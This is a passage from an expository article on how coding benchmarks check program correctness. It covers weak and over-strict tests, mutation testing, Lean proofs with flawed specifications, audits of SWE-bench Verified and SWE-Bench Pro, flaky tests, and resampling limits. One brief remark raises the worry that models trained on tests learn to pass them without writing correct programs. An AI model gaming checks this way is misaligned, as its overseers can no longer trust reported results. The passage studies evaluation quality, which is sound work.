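2. A program makes many more by changing these inputs according to their type. It might add 1 to a number, or remove or repeat an item in a list.
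3. Hand-written conditions, which 83 of the 164 tasks needed, remove invalid inputs such as a negative number where the task allows only positive ones.
4. The grader runs the model's program and the reference solution on each input and compares the results.

The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. (The first figure is higher than the 7.7 given earlier because Liu and colleagues counted some random checks as separate tests.) Almost every score for the 26 models fell. With one answer per task, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, because 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests, or one in seven, failed the new ones. The largest drop for single answers was 23.1%, so the figure Amrollahi and colleagues give, that the new tests broke about a third of the solutions that had passed, is too high for most models.

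ChatGPT wrote one such program for a task that asks for the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The program sorts the common items but then converts them to a set, which has no guaranteed order in Python. For small sets of whole numbers, standard Python normally arranges the items by their remainder when divided by 8. Items such as 2, 3 and 4 therefore happen to come out in order, and the program passed all the original tests. When the lists have 1, 6 and 8 in common, it returns 8, 1, 6.

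Weak tests also changed the ranking of models. ChatGPT scored higher than the open model Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests (73.2% to 71.3%) but lower on the new ones (63.4% to 67.1%). Because the original tests overstated some models' scores more than others, they were unreliable for comparing models.

Human programmers make the same kinds of mistakes. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, though three of these were only slow. The solution to a task about checking dates contained the condition `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python evaluates "and" before "or", so this rejects the 31st of every month. None of the original tests caught it. The researchers rewrote all the reference solutions before using them, because otherwise the new tests would have been wrong too. They left MBPP for future work, and an extended version, MBPP+, has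 since come out.

False accepts are also likely on SWE-bench, where the median task has only one test of whether a patch resolves the issue. Amrollahi and colleagues cite two follow-up studies. SWE-Bench+ (2024) flagged 55.36% of the successful patches it audited as suspicious, though it did not show that all of these were wrong. UTBoost (2025) used a language model to write extra tests, which exposed 92 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted. Reviewers have also found low-coverage tests in the newer SWE-Bench Pro. Even when a patch works, a project's maintainers might refuse it.

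### Code coverage and mutation testing

Nobody can list every possible wrong program, so developers measure the quality of a set of tests indirectly. The most common measure is code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision, such as the "yes" side of an "if". Low coverage is a clear sign that the tests may miss mistakes, because they can't find mistakes in code they never run.

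High coverage is weak evidence that a program is correct. Suppose a function decides whether someone is an adult with the single line `return age >= 18`. Tests with the ages 10 and 40 run all of it, so coverage is 100%, but they would also pass if the line were `return age > 18`. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If a function should return a number's absolute value but returns the number unchanged, a single test with the input 3 passes and gives 100% coverage.

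Mutation testing addresses the first of these problems. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small error, such as `>` in place of `>=`. Each copy is called a mutant, and a test that fails on it is said to kill it. The share of mutants killed measures the strength of the tests. Testing the ages 10 and 40 doesn't kill the mutant `age > 18`, but testing 18 does.

The method has two weaknesses. First, some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, a function that returns the larger of a and b gives the same result whether it tests a > b or a ≥ b. No program can identify all such cases, so a score below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the tests are weak. Second, the planted errors are tiny edits to a correct solution, so tests that kill every mutant can still miss larger mistakes that a model may make, such as misreading the task or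 choosing an algorithm that doesn't work.

Liu and colleagues tried to shrink their very large test suite. They started with HumanEval's own tests and added just enough of the new ones to run the same branches as the full suite, kill the same mutants, or catch the same wrong programs by other models. The results for GPT-4 are below, with percentages converted to numbers of programs.

| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4 programs accepted | Wrong programs caught, out of 20 |
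|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval's own | 9.6 | 145 | 0 |
| Enough for the same branches | 11.3 | 141 | 4 |
| Enough to kill the same mutants | 11.4 | 136 | 9 |
| Enough to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 129 | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 128 | 17 |
| Full suite | 764.1 | 125 | 20 |

Tests with the same branch coverage as the full suite missed 16 of the 20 wrong programs. Tests chosen to catch mutants missed fewer, and tests chosen to catch real mistakes by other models missed far fewer than either, presumably because different models tend to make similar mistakes. The table also shows that the choice of tests matters more than their number, since 16 well-chosen tests caught nearly as many wrong programs as 764.

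Later work has reached a similar conclusion with current models. *VERINA* (2025) is a benchmark of 189 tasks in Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. Its tests cover every line of the code, but they averaged only 6 input-output pairs per task. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) increased that average to 370, and GPT-5.5's score for writing programs fell from 96.8% to 86.2%, a loss of 20 tasks.

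Bai and colleagues also made a smaller test suite using a version of mutation testing in which a language model writes the faulty programs. One task is to sort a list, and the faulty programs include one that reverses the list, one that returns it unchanged and one that returns only zeros. The input 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 is completely out of order and catches six of the seven faulty programs shown, but it misses the one that reverses the list, since reversing a descending list sorts it.

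### Proofs that cover every input

Instead of testing a program on some inputs, one can prove that it is right for all of them. Verus, described in the first section, searches for much of the proof automatically. In Lean, the programmer or model has to supply a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

Here is a complete example, simplified from a task in Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, a benchmark of programs with proofs.

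```
def add (x y : Int) : Int := x + y

theorem add_correct (x y : Int) : add x y - x - y = 0 := by
  unfold add
  omega
```

The first line is the program, which adds two whole numbers. The theorem's statement, up to the second `:=`, is the specification. It requires that for all whole numbers x and y, subtracting both from the result leaves zero. The last two lines are the proof. `unfold add` replaces the function with its definition, so the claim becomes x + y − x − y = 0. `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic facts, then proves it. CLEVER uses subtraction in the specification so that a model can't just copy the program from it.

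A function that should add x and y but multiplies them instead would pass a test with the inputs 2 and 2, because both operations give 4. But nobody could prove that the function always returns x + y, because for 1 and 1 it returns 1 instead of 2.

Commands such as `omega` produce a detailed proof, in which every step follows from definitions and axioms by one of a fixed set of rules. The kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. A grader needs to trust only the kernel, whether a person, a search program or a language model found the proof. The proof is a certificate, like the solution to a puzzle, except that it covers infinitely many inputs. Rice's result about program analysis isn't an obstacle, because the kernel only has to check an existing proof.

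Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so that they can work on the rest first, and it lets them add their own axioms. Either can let an unproved claim pass, so a checker for model outputs should reject both. The kernel also doesn't check speed unless the specification includes it, so a program that takes a thousand years to run can have a valid proof.

Most importantly, the kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Thakur and colleagues give an example from FVAPPS, a set of 4,715 problems with specifications written by a language model. In the problem, an election candidate can win each voter either by paying them or by first persuading enough others, and the program must find the least the candidate can spend to win every vote. The theorems require the answer to be at least zero, no more than the total cost of paying everyone, and zero in some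 simple cases. A function that always returns 0 satisfies all of them, and Lean accepts the proofs.

### Writing the specification

CLEVER tries to avoid this problem by using handwritten specifications for 161 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Writing them took an average of 25 minutes per task, and review by a second person took another 15, for a total of about 107 hours. In the benchmark's first stage, a model reads the task in ordinary language, writes its own specification and proves that it is equivalent to the hidden human one. In the second stage, the model writes a program and proves that it meets the human specification. In 2025, the models and proof-search tools that Thakur and colleagues tested completed both stages for at most one task, adding two numbers.

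A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three coding agents that could search Lean's library and run the proof checker as they worked on the benchmark. The best completed 59 tasks. The agents used newer models and also had more time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better models, but the change is still very large.

The agents also reported that many of the human specifications were wrong. Sosso and colleagues counted 80 out of 161, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the error was a slip in writing Lean. A typical slip is writing "and" instead of "if". For example, "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest item" is a sensible specification, but "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest item" is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy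 it. Most of the other errors came from misreading the task.

A specification that is too weak causes false accepts, unlike an impossible one, which causes false rejects. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications. These proofs don't show that the programs do what the task asked, although the programs may well do it.

To show that two specifications are equivalent in CLEVER, the model has to prove that a program meets one on all inputs if and only if it meets the other. This is trivially true if no program can meet either one, so two impossible specifications count as equivalent even if they describe completely different tasks. This happened for two of the flawed tasks. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring an example program that satisfies each of them.

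A few other tasks turned out to be impossible because they depend on unsolved mathematical questions. One asks for the nth prime number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the previous two). It is easy to write a program that looks for this number and to test it on the first ten. But proving that the program always finishes would require proving that the sequence contains infinitely many primes, and nobody knows whether it does.

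VERINA instead relies mainly on testing the specification, which should accept the right output for each input and reject wrong ones. As with programs, a flawed specification can pass its tests, because obviously wrong outputs are usually easy to reject. Bai and colleagues therefore looked for outputs that were wrong but plausible. They had models write specifications, asked a stronger model to write programs that satisfied those specifications without doing the task, and kept the wrong outputs that the specifications accepted. Adding these outputs to the tests lowered GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications from 68.8% to 44.4%, more than twice its drop for writing programs. Even a leading model was therefore much worse at stating precisely what a simple function should do than at writing the function.

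Larger collections have flawed specifications too. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) contains 12,504 tasks in three languages and includes some with incomplete or inconsistent specifications, partly so that researchers can practise repairing them.

### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that they should, at least for some tasks. In their view, test-based benchmarks are stuck in a cycle in which models reach nearly perfect scores, someone finds wrong programs among the accepted ones, and a stricter but still finite set of tests follows. They also worry that models trained to pass tests will get better at passing them without writing correct programs more often. They don't want to abandon tests, and accept that better ones close many gaps in practice.

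To see how often tests and proofs come apart, they had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for VERINA and for VeriBench, a similar set of 153 Lean tasks. If a program passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Result | VERINA | VeriBench |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 1 |
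| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 59 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 61 |
| Didn't compile | 37 | 32 |

The experiment didn't confirm a single false accept with either model, and the researchers concede that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. But this doesn't show that VERINA's tests are good enough, because the model could prove a program wrong only by guessing an input that made the program fail, and guessing is a poor way to find rare errors. When Bai and colleagues instead ran programs on hundreds of inputs, GPT-5.5's score on the same benchmark fell by 20 tasks.

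The small number of successful proofs is also weaker evidence about the model's ability than it seems, because each response was limited to 4,096 tokens and the model received Lean's error messages but no search tools. In Sosso and colleagues' experiment, an agent with the same model and better tools proved its programs correct for 70 of the 78 CLEVER tasks that had sound specifications. Those tasks were different, but they were also short, single functions. Progress has also been quick. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that nine models in the original vericoding evaluation had together solved only 25.4% of the VERINA tasks.

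Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench's projects. In one, SymPy was supposed to list the rearrangements of a sequence that leave no element in its original place. It compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original, so it worked only when the original was sorted. The project's tests had missed this. With a short specification, the researchers could prove the old code wrong and the corrected code right.

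The six cases show that ordinary tests miss bugs that a specification can catch. They don't show that SWE-bench would accept the faulty code, since every task there includes a test that fails until someone fixes the bug. The proofs cover Lean versions of the code, not the Python that people run. The researchers also chose the six cases from about twenty attempts. In the SymPy example, the specification requires only that every accepted rearrangement be valid. The researchers kept it narrow on purpose, to target one bug, but a function that rejected everything would also satisfy it, so the proof doesn't establish that the function works.

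The most serious objection to relying on proofs is that someone still has to write and check the specification. Amrollahi and colleagues reply that a benchmark needs this work only once per task, and that a specification is easier to review than a set of tests because it states outright what the program should do. The first point is reasonable, but the second looks optimistic after the CLEVER audit. People wrote and reviewed those specifications with care, for tasks as simple as HumanEval's, and half were wrong. By comparison, Liu and colleagues had found defects in only 11% of HumanEval's reference programs. For now, an ordinary specification is no more trustworthy than an ordinary program, though reviewers may get better at this and tools could catch many of the slips in Lean.

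Another difficulty is that nearly all of these benchmarks consist of single functions, whereas most software has many files, stored data and parts that run at the same time. *P³* (2026) introduces a more realistic Lean benchmark based on code libraries from GitHub.

Tests and proofs also make up for each other's weaknesses. A proof covers inputs that no tester thought of, while a test can expose a bad specification. The function that returns 0 for every election passes the kernel's check, but it would fail any test whose correct answer isn't 0.

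## Correct programs that fail their tests

Tests can also reject programs that meet a task's requirements. The SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551 involves Pyreverse, a tool that comes with the Python code checker pylint and draws diagrams of a program's classes. The task is to make these diagrams show the types that programmers write in their code, such as `str` in `a: str = None`. The developers who made this change added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the task description never mentions that name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a valid patch without a function of that name fails because Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file. SWE-bench's builders had tried to discard such tasks but missed this one.

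In another task, sympy-18199, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17, so 0 should be among the answers for n = 5, a = 17² and p = 17. A small patch can fix this, but the developers' pull request also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p isn't prime. The task describes only this issue, but its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

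The developers of both projects made no mistake in writing tests to confirm the one fix they had in front of them. The problem arose when a benchmark used those tests to grade other people's fixes. Adding a sentence that names the function would repair the pylint task, but the SymPy task needs either a longer description or fewer tests.

### What a developer could reasonably infer

Tests can fairly check some requirements that the task doesn't state. If an issue reports that a function crashes on one empty list, a developer should expect tests with other empty lists. To judge whether tests are too strict, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, imagine a competent developer who works on the project and has read the task, but hasn't seen the tests or the original fix. The tests are too strict if any reasonable, correct fix by such a developer would fail.

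For example, in one issue reported for the web framework Django, a date-selection widget crashes when someone submits a very large year, month or day. The test passes only if the widget returns "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the widget already does with other invalid dates, would also stop the crash but would fail the test.

Other cases are less clear. Brand and Denain counted one task as invalid because the issue mentions only negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. A careful developer would probably have fixed both, so another reviewer could reasonably call the task valid. Any count of over-strict tests depends on many such judgments.

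### Two rounds of review

SWE-bench Verified exists because so many of the original SWE-bench tasks had these problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and that one reviewer's serious objection was enough to remove a task. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions, and the review removed 68.3% in all. In one original task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asks why a function ignores its `copy` setting. A patch passes only if it produces a warning in the exact words that scikit-learn's developers chose while discussing their own fix.

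GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original tasks to 33.2% on the 500 tasks in the new set. The new set was easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks.

Some flawed tasks remained. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these tasks to be flawed.

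| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fix an implementation detail | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

The audit found 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% figure can't be the rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, and over-strict tests are one reason a model keeps failing. Some news coverage, including The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, gave it as the rate for the whole benchmark.

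If the reviewers judged those 82 correctly, 16% is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Some of those probably have over-strict tests too, which o3 passed by matching the developers' choices or by reproducing their fix from its training data.

### Why the estimates differ

In 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They started with the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion of all 85 were invalid, that would be about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

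Brand and Denain intended 10% as an upper bound, but OpenAI's minimum is well above it. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the gap, because Brand and Denain rejected 35% of the tasks where faults should be most common, while OpenAI rejected 59.4% of a broader group. Perhaps OpenAI's six reviewers per task noticed faults that Brand and Denain missed, or expected developers to infer less.

An even lower figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, asked maintainers of three projects to review 31 patches for 27 issues, all of which had failed the automatic tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%. The three projects also don't include Django, the source of nearly half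 the benchmark. The maintainers were deciding whether they would merge each patch, so they may have rejected some that worked but were badly written.

METR also measured something different from the other two. The share of tasks with over-strict tests differs from both the share of correct patches that fail and the share of failed patches that are correct. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have over-strict tests, which reject half of the correct patches for those tasks. The tests for the other 80 tasks make no errors, and each model does equally well on both groups.

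| Correct patches out of 100 | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches rejected | Share of rejected patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90 | 1% |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 47% |

The tests in every row are the same and reject 10% of correct patches, but as models improve, correct patches make up a larger share of the failures. METR's patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so its low figure doesn't show that over-strict tests are rare, and the figure for newer models is probably higher.

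Researchers sometimes report the share of tasks with faulty tests as if it were the share of valid patches rejected. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that adds tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong patches, found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks had copied details of the reference solution, and corrected them. It calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many valid patches the tests would have rejected. The 53 cases also show that adding tests to reduce false accepts can create false rejects.

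### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, examined all 500 tasks, not only the difficult ones. Two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each task's description with its tests without seeing the original fix. Each model scored every task from 1 to 4, and the researchers flagged the 117 tasks (23%) that both models scored at least 3.

The researchers tested the two judges on tasks that people had already assessed. The pair flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier reviewers had found over-strict and 4% of the tasks known to be fine. The fine tasks were easy to recognize, because all three original reviewers had approved each one and at least 90% of the top submissions had solved it, so the judges probably make more mistakes on borderline tasks.

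The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. Part of that gap could be because the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed.

Some of those patches may still be wrong, because looser tests can also accept incorrect code. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of rejected patches that were correct, but the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that over-strict tests caused many of the failures. If all the newly passing patches were correct, scores would rise by up to 12 percentage points.

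Roughly a fifth of SWE-bench Verified tasks seem to have tests that can reject a correct patch. OpenAI's minimum of 16% and Aggarwal and Hu's 23% both fit that estimate, and both come from more thorough reviews than the earlier range of 5% to 10%.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark by the data company Scale AI. Its tasks involve larger code changes in several programming languages, and people rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people also checked the tests for relevance and flakiness (passing on some runs and failing on others with the same code).

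These precautions weren't enough. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI published an audit of the tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then ran the flagged tasks' tests and inspected the code, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%.

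OpenAI summarizes the result as about 30% and sorts most of the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests require a particular implementation.
- Underspecified prompts leave out something that the hidden tests check and that a developer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour.
- Low-coverage tests miss part of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.

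Low-coverage tests accept incorrect patches, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how many tasks reject correct ones. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. If each task is counted only once, the other faults affect 24.7% and 23.3% respectively, so the two reviews disagreed mainly about how many tests were too weak.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months.

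### Checking OpenAI's findings

OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. The Decoder suggested in February that OpenAI might benefit from retiring a benchmark whose leaked solutions could make rivals, especially open-source models, look better. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't easily check what standard its reviewers applied.

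Datacurve, another company, had already criticized SWE-Bench Pro in May. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve reported that the benchmark had wrongly passed or wrongly failed about a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. But Datacurve was promoting its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE, at the time.

The response from SWE-Bench Pro's makers is more convincing, because they had less reason to exaggerate faults in their own work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks with a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI. They repaired 391, removed 89, and released the remaining 642 as a new version.

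| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The grading software or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, but fewer tasks than that were broken. For 223 tasks, the team changed only files used in grading, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests, and another 15 tasks got new wording that fixed no defect. The first two rows most closely match the faults in this section. They contain 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, which is fairly close to OpenAI's figures without low-coverage tests. Aggarwal and Hu's judge models flagged 35% of the same benchmark, but the researchers couldn't measure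 false alarms on it because they had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be fine.

In one faulty task, the instructions told the model to use an application's folder name when no other name was available. Two AI agents did so and reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", because the developers' patch removed the ".app" ending. Dan and colleagues repaired the task by adding this requirement to the instructions. They never changed a test to match the instructions, and they discarded tasks whose tests were faulty.

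To check a repair, they gave the new instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the old version nor the reference solution, and kept the repair only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests. This is a good check because it shows that someone can pass using the instructions alone.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, so nearly all the tasks must be solvable, although some of the added instructions may also have made them easier. Such a high score makes it hard to compare the best models, so the researchers also released a harder set of 51 tasks.

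### Verdicts that change between runs

A correct program may pass even a fair test once and fail it the next time, because the result depends on something other than the program.

| What changes | How a correct program can fail |
|---|---|
| Library version | The test expects an error message that a newer version words differently |
| Clock | The test expects a person born on 1 January 2000 to be 26, which stops being true in 2027 |
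| Network | The test downloads a file, and the connection is down |
| Random seed | The average of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 has to be within 0.05 of 0.5, but about one run in 12 misses |
| Machine speed | The test has a one-second limit, and other programs are using the processor |
| Floating-point order | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when added from the left but 0.6 from the right, and a program running on several processors may use either order |

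Small failure rates add up, because a patch normally has to pass every test. The median SWE-bench task has 51 tests of existing behaviour. If each test fails at random once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, about 5% of correct patches will fail at least one.

Many faults come from the software that runs the tests. In SWE-Bench Pro, the program that grades Go patches originally ran the tests for an entire project. Dan and colleagues limited it to the relevant parts on 253 tasks, which removed timeouts and out-of-memory crashes. Another program started up to 128 processes at once for small test files, then crashed and reported that no tests had run. They capped it at four processes. In some runs, compiled files left behind by an agent made the grader test the original code instead of the patch.

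For 16 of the removed tasks, the list of required tests included a whole test file. Any unreliable test in that file could therefore make a correct patch fail, even if the test was unrelated to the issue.

Other environment faults give the same wrong verdict every time. One container lacked SoftHSM, a program that imitates a security device, so a test that needed it was skipped, and the grader counted the skip as a failure.

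### Containers, repeated runs and reference solutions

Testers usually handle changes in software versions with a pinned container, which fixes the exact version of every program and library the tests need. OpenAI and SWE-bench's original team switched to containers in 2024 because faulty setups could make tests fail regardless of the patch. A container doesn't fix the date or the machine's speed. Testers also need to set the clock and the random seed, replace network connections with stored responses, and allow generous time limits unless speed is part of the task.

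Repeated runs can find unreliable tests before anyone uses them for grading, but a few runs aren't enough. If a test fails at random in 5% of runs, then by the formula for random inputs, a correct solution has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Repeating tests during grading is riskier. If a tester reruns only the patches that fail and accepts any later pass, a faulty patch that passes half the time has a 75% chance of being accepted within two runs. It is better to remove or repair the unreliable test, or to decide in advance how many times to test every patch and how many of those runs it must pass.

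A tester should also confirm, as SWE-bench's builders did, that the reference solution passes the tests and that the unmodified code fails them. If the reference solution fails, there is a fault in the solution, the tests or the environment. Dan and colleagues ran both checks on all 642 tasks in their new version, and every task gave the expected results.

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) tested the reference solutions for all 113 tasks in Datacurve's benchmark in under an hour, for less than a dollar. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a program that the grader needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, and each failed again when run alone. Kim didn't establish whether those four had bad solutions, unreliable tests or outdated environments.

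These checks can't detect a test that is too closely tied to the reference solution. The pylint task passes both checks because the developers' patch contains `get_annotation` and the old code doesn't. To find the fault, someone has to write another correct solution without seeing the first, or notice that the test requires a name that doesn't appear in the task.

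## Using a check to select answers and to train models

If a model can write answers with little compute, a program can check them one by one and return the first that passes. Researchers call this resampling. With a sound check, such as the Game of 24 program, the user gets either a right answer or none. Unit tests sometimes accept wrong programs, which limits the benefit of extra samples.

### The ceiling on resampling

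Suppose each sample is correct and accepted with probability p, wrong but accepted with probability q, and rejected with probability r = 1 − p − q, independently of the other samples. The process ends with a correct answer if the check accepts a correct first sample, or rejects the first and accepts a correct second one, and so on. Adding up these cases gives

p + rp + r²p + … = p / (1 − r) = p / (p + q).

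Drawing more samples makes the check more likely to accept an answer, but it doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer is right. If each sample has probability p of being correct and accepted, and probability q of being wrong and accepted, then a process limited to n samples returns a correct answer with probability p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ). *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to several models and repeated checks.

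The table applies it to two problems. For both, 5% of samples are wrong answers that the check accepts, but the model is much better at the first problem.

| Samples allowed | Easier problem (p = 0.20): right answer | Easier problem: wrong answer | Harder problem (p = 0.01): right answer | Harder problem: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 75% | 19% | 8% | 38% |
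| 100 | 80% | 20% | 17% | 83% |

The ceilings are 0.20/0.25 = 80% and 0.01/0.06 = 17%. On the harder problem, 100 samples raise the chance of a right answer from 1% to 17%, but also raise the chance of a wrong one from 5% to 83%. The ceiling is lower on hard problems because right answers are rare there, so most of the answers that pass are wrong.

For the same reason, an answer that passes after many failures is less likely to be right. If half the problems in a set are like the easier one and half like the harder one, 68% of answers that pass on the first try are right, compared with 36% of those that pass only on the 11th. This is because most of the problems still unsolved by then are hard ones.

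Lowering q raises the ceiling, which drawing more samples cannot do. If better tests lowered q from 0.05 to 0.005 on the harder problem, the ceiling would rise from 17% to 67%.

False rejects do less damage than false accepts. If the check never accepts a wrong answer, false rejects only increase the number of samples needed. If it does accept some, they also lower the ceiling, because they reduce p but not q. For example, rejecting half the correct answers to the easier problem would lower its ceiling from 80% to 67%.

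*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, a 2026 benchmark paper on reviving old software, reports an audit that found 28 defects in the benchmark's checks, of which 24 caused false rejects and 2 caused false accepts. False accepts may be undercounted, because people tend to investigate surprising failures but not ordinary passes.

### Two results from 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) reported large gains from repeated sampling. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, with one sample per task and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Their measure, coverage, is the share of tasks for which at least one sample passes, also known as pass@k. They argue that where a program can verify answers, as in coding and formal proofs,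 higher coverage directly improves performance.

This is right for formal proofs, provided the theorem states what people wanted. For SWE-bench, as with Codex's 100 samples on HumanEval, it holds only for someone who has the tests, because the same tests were used to select the successful patch and to score it. This also hides every false accept, since a wrong patch that passes the tests counts as a success.

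Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP to filter programs and EvalPlus's extended tests to decide which were correct. With at least 50 samples per task from each model, they found that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. In many cases, a weak model couldn't match the accuracy of a strong model's single attempt even with unlimited samples. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in this analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

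They then asked how many samples are worth drawing when a wrong answer does harm. They generated 200 samples for each HumanEval task and calculated the average reward for every limit on the number of samples, up to 200. A right answer earned 1 point, finding no passing program earned 0, and a wrong program that passed carried a penalty of between 0 and 8 points. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was at most 5 samples for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

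The limit is this low because, with a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, an answer is worth accepting only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The easier problem in the table above just breaks even, while the harder one loses more than 3 points per accepted answer. The first few samples mostly solve easy problems, and later ones increasingly return wrong answers to hard ones. If the penalty is high enough, the best choice is not to use the model at all.

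The figure of 5 samples isn't a general rule. When the penalty for a wrong answer was small, some of the models did best with far more samples, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why models differed so much. The models are also old, and stronger ones would solve more of these tasks on the first attempt. But the formula for the ceiling still applies to newer models on problems that are hard for them.

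### What later work adds

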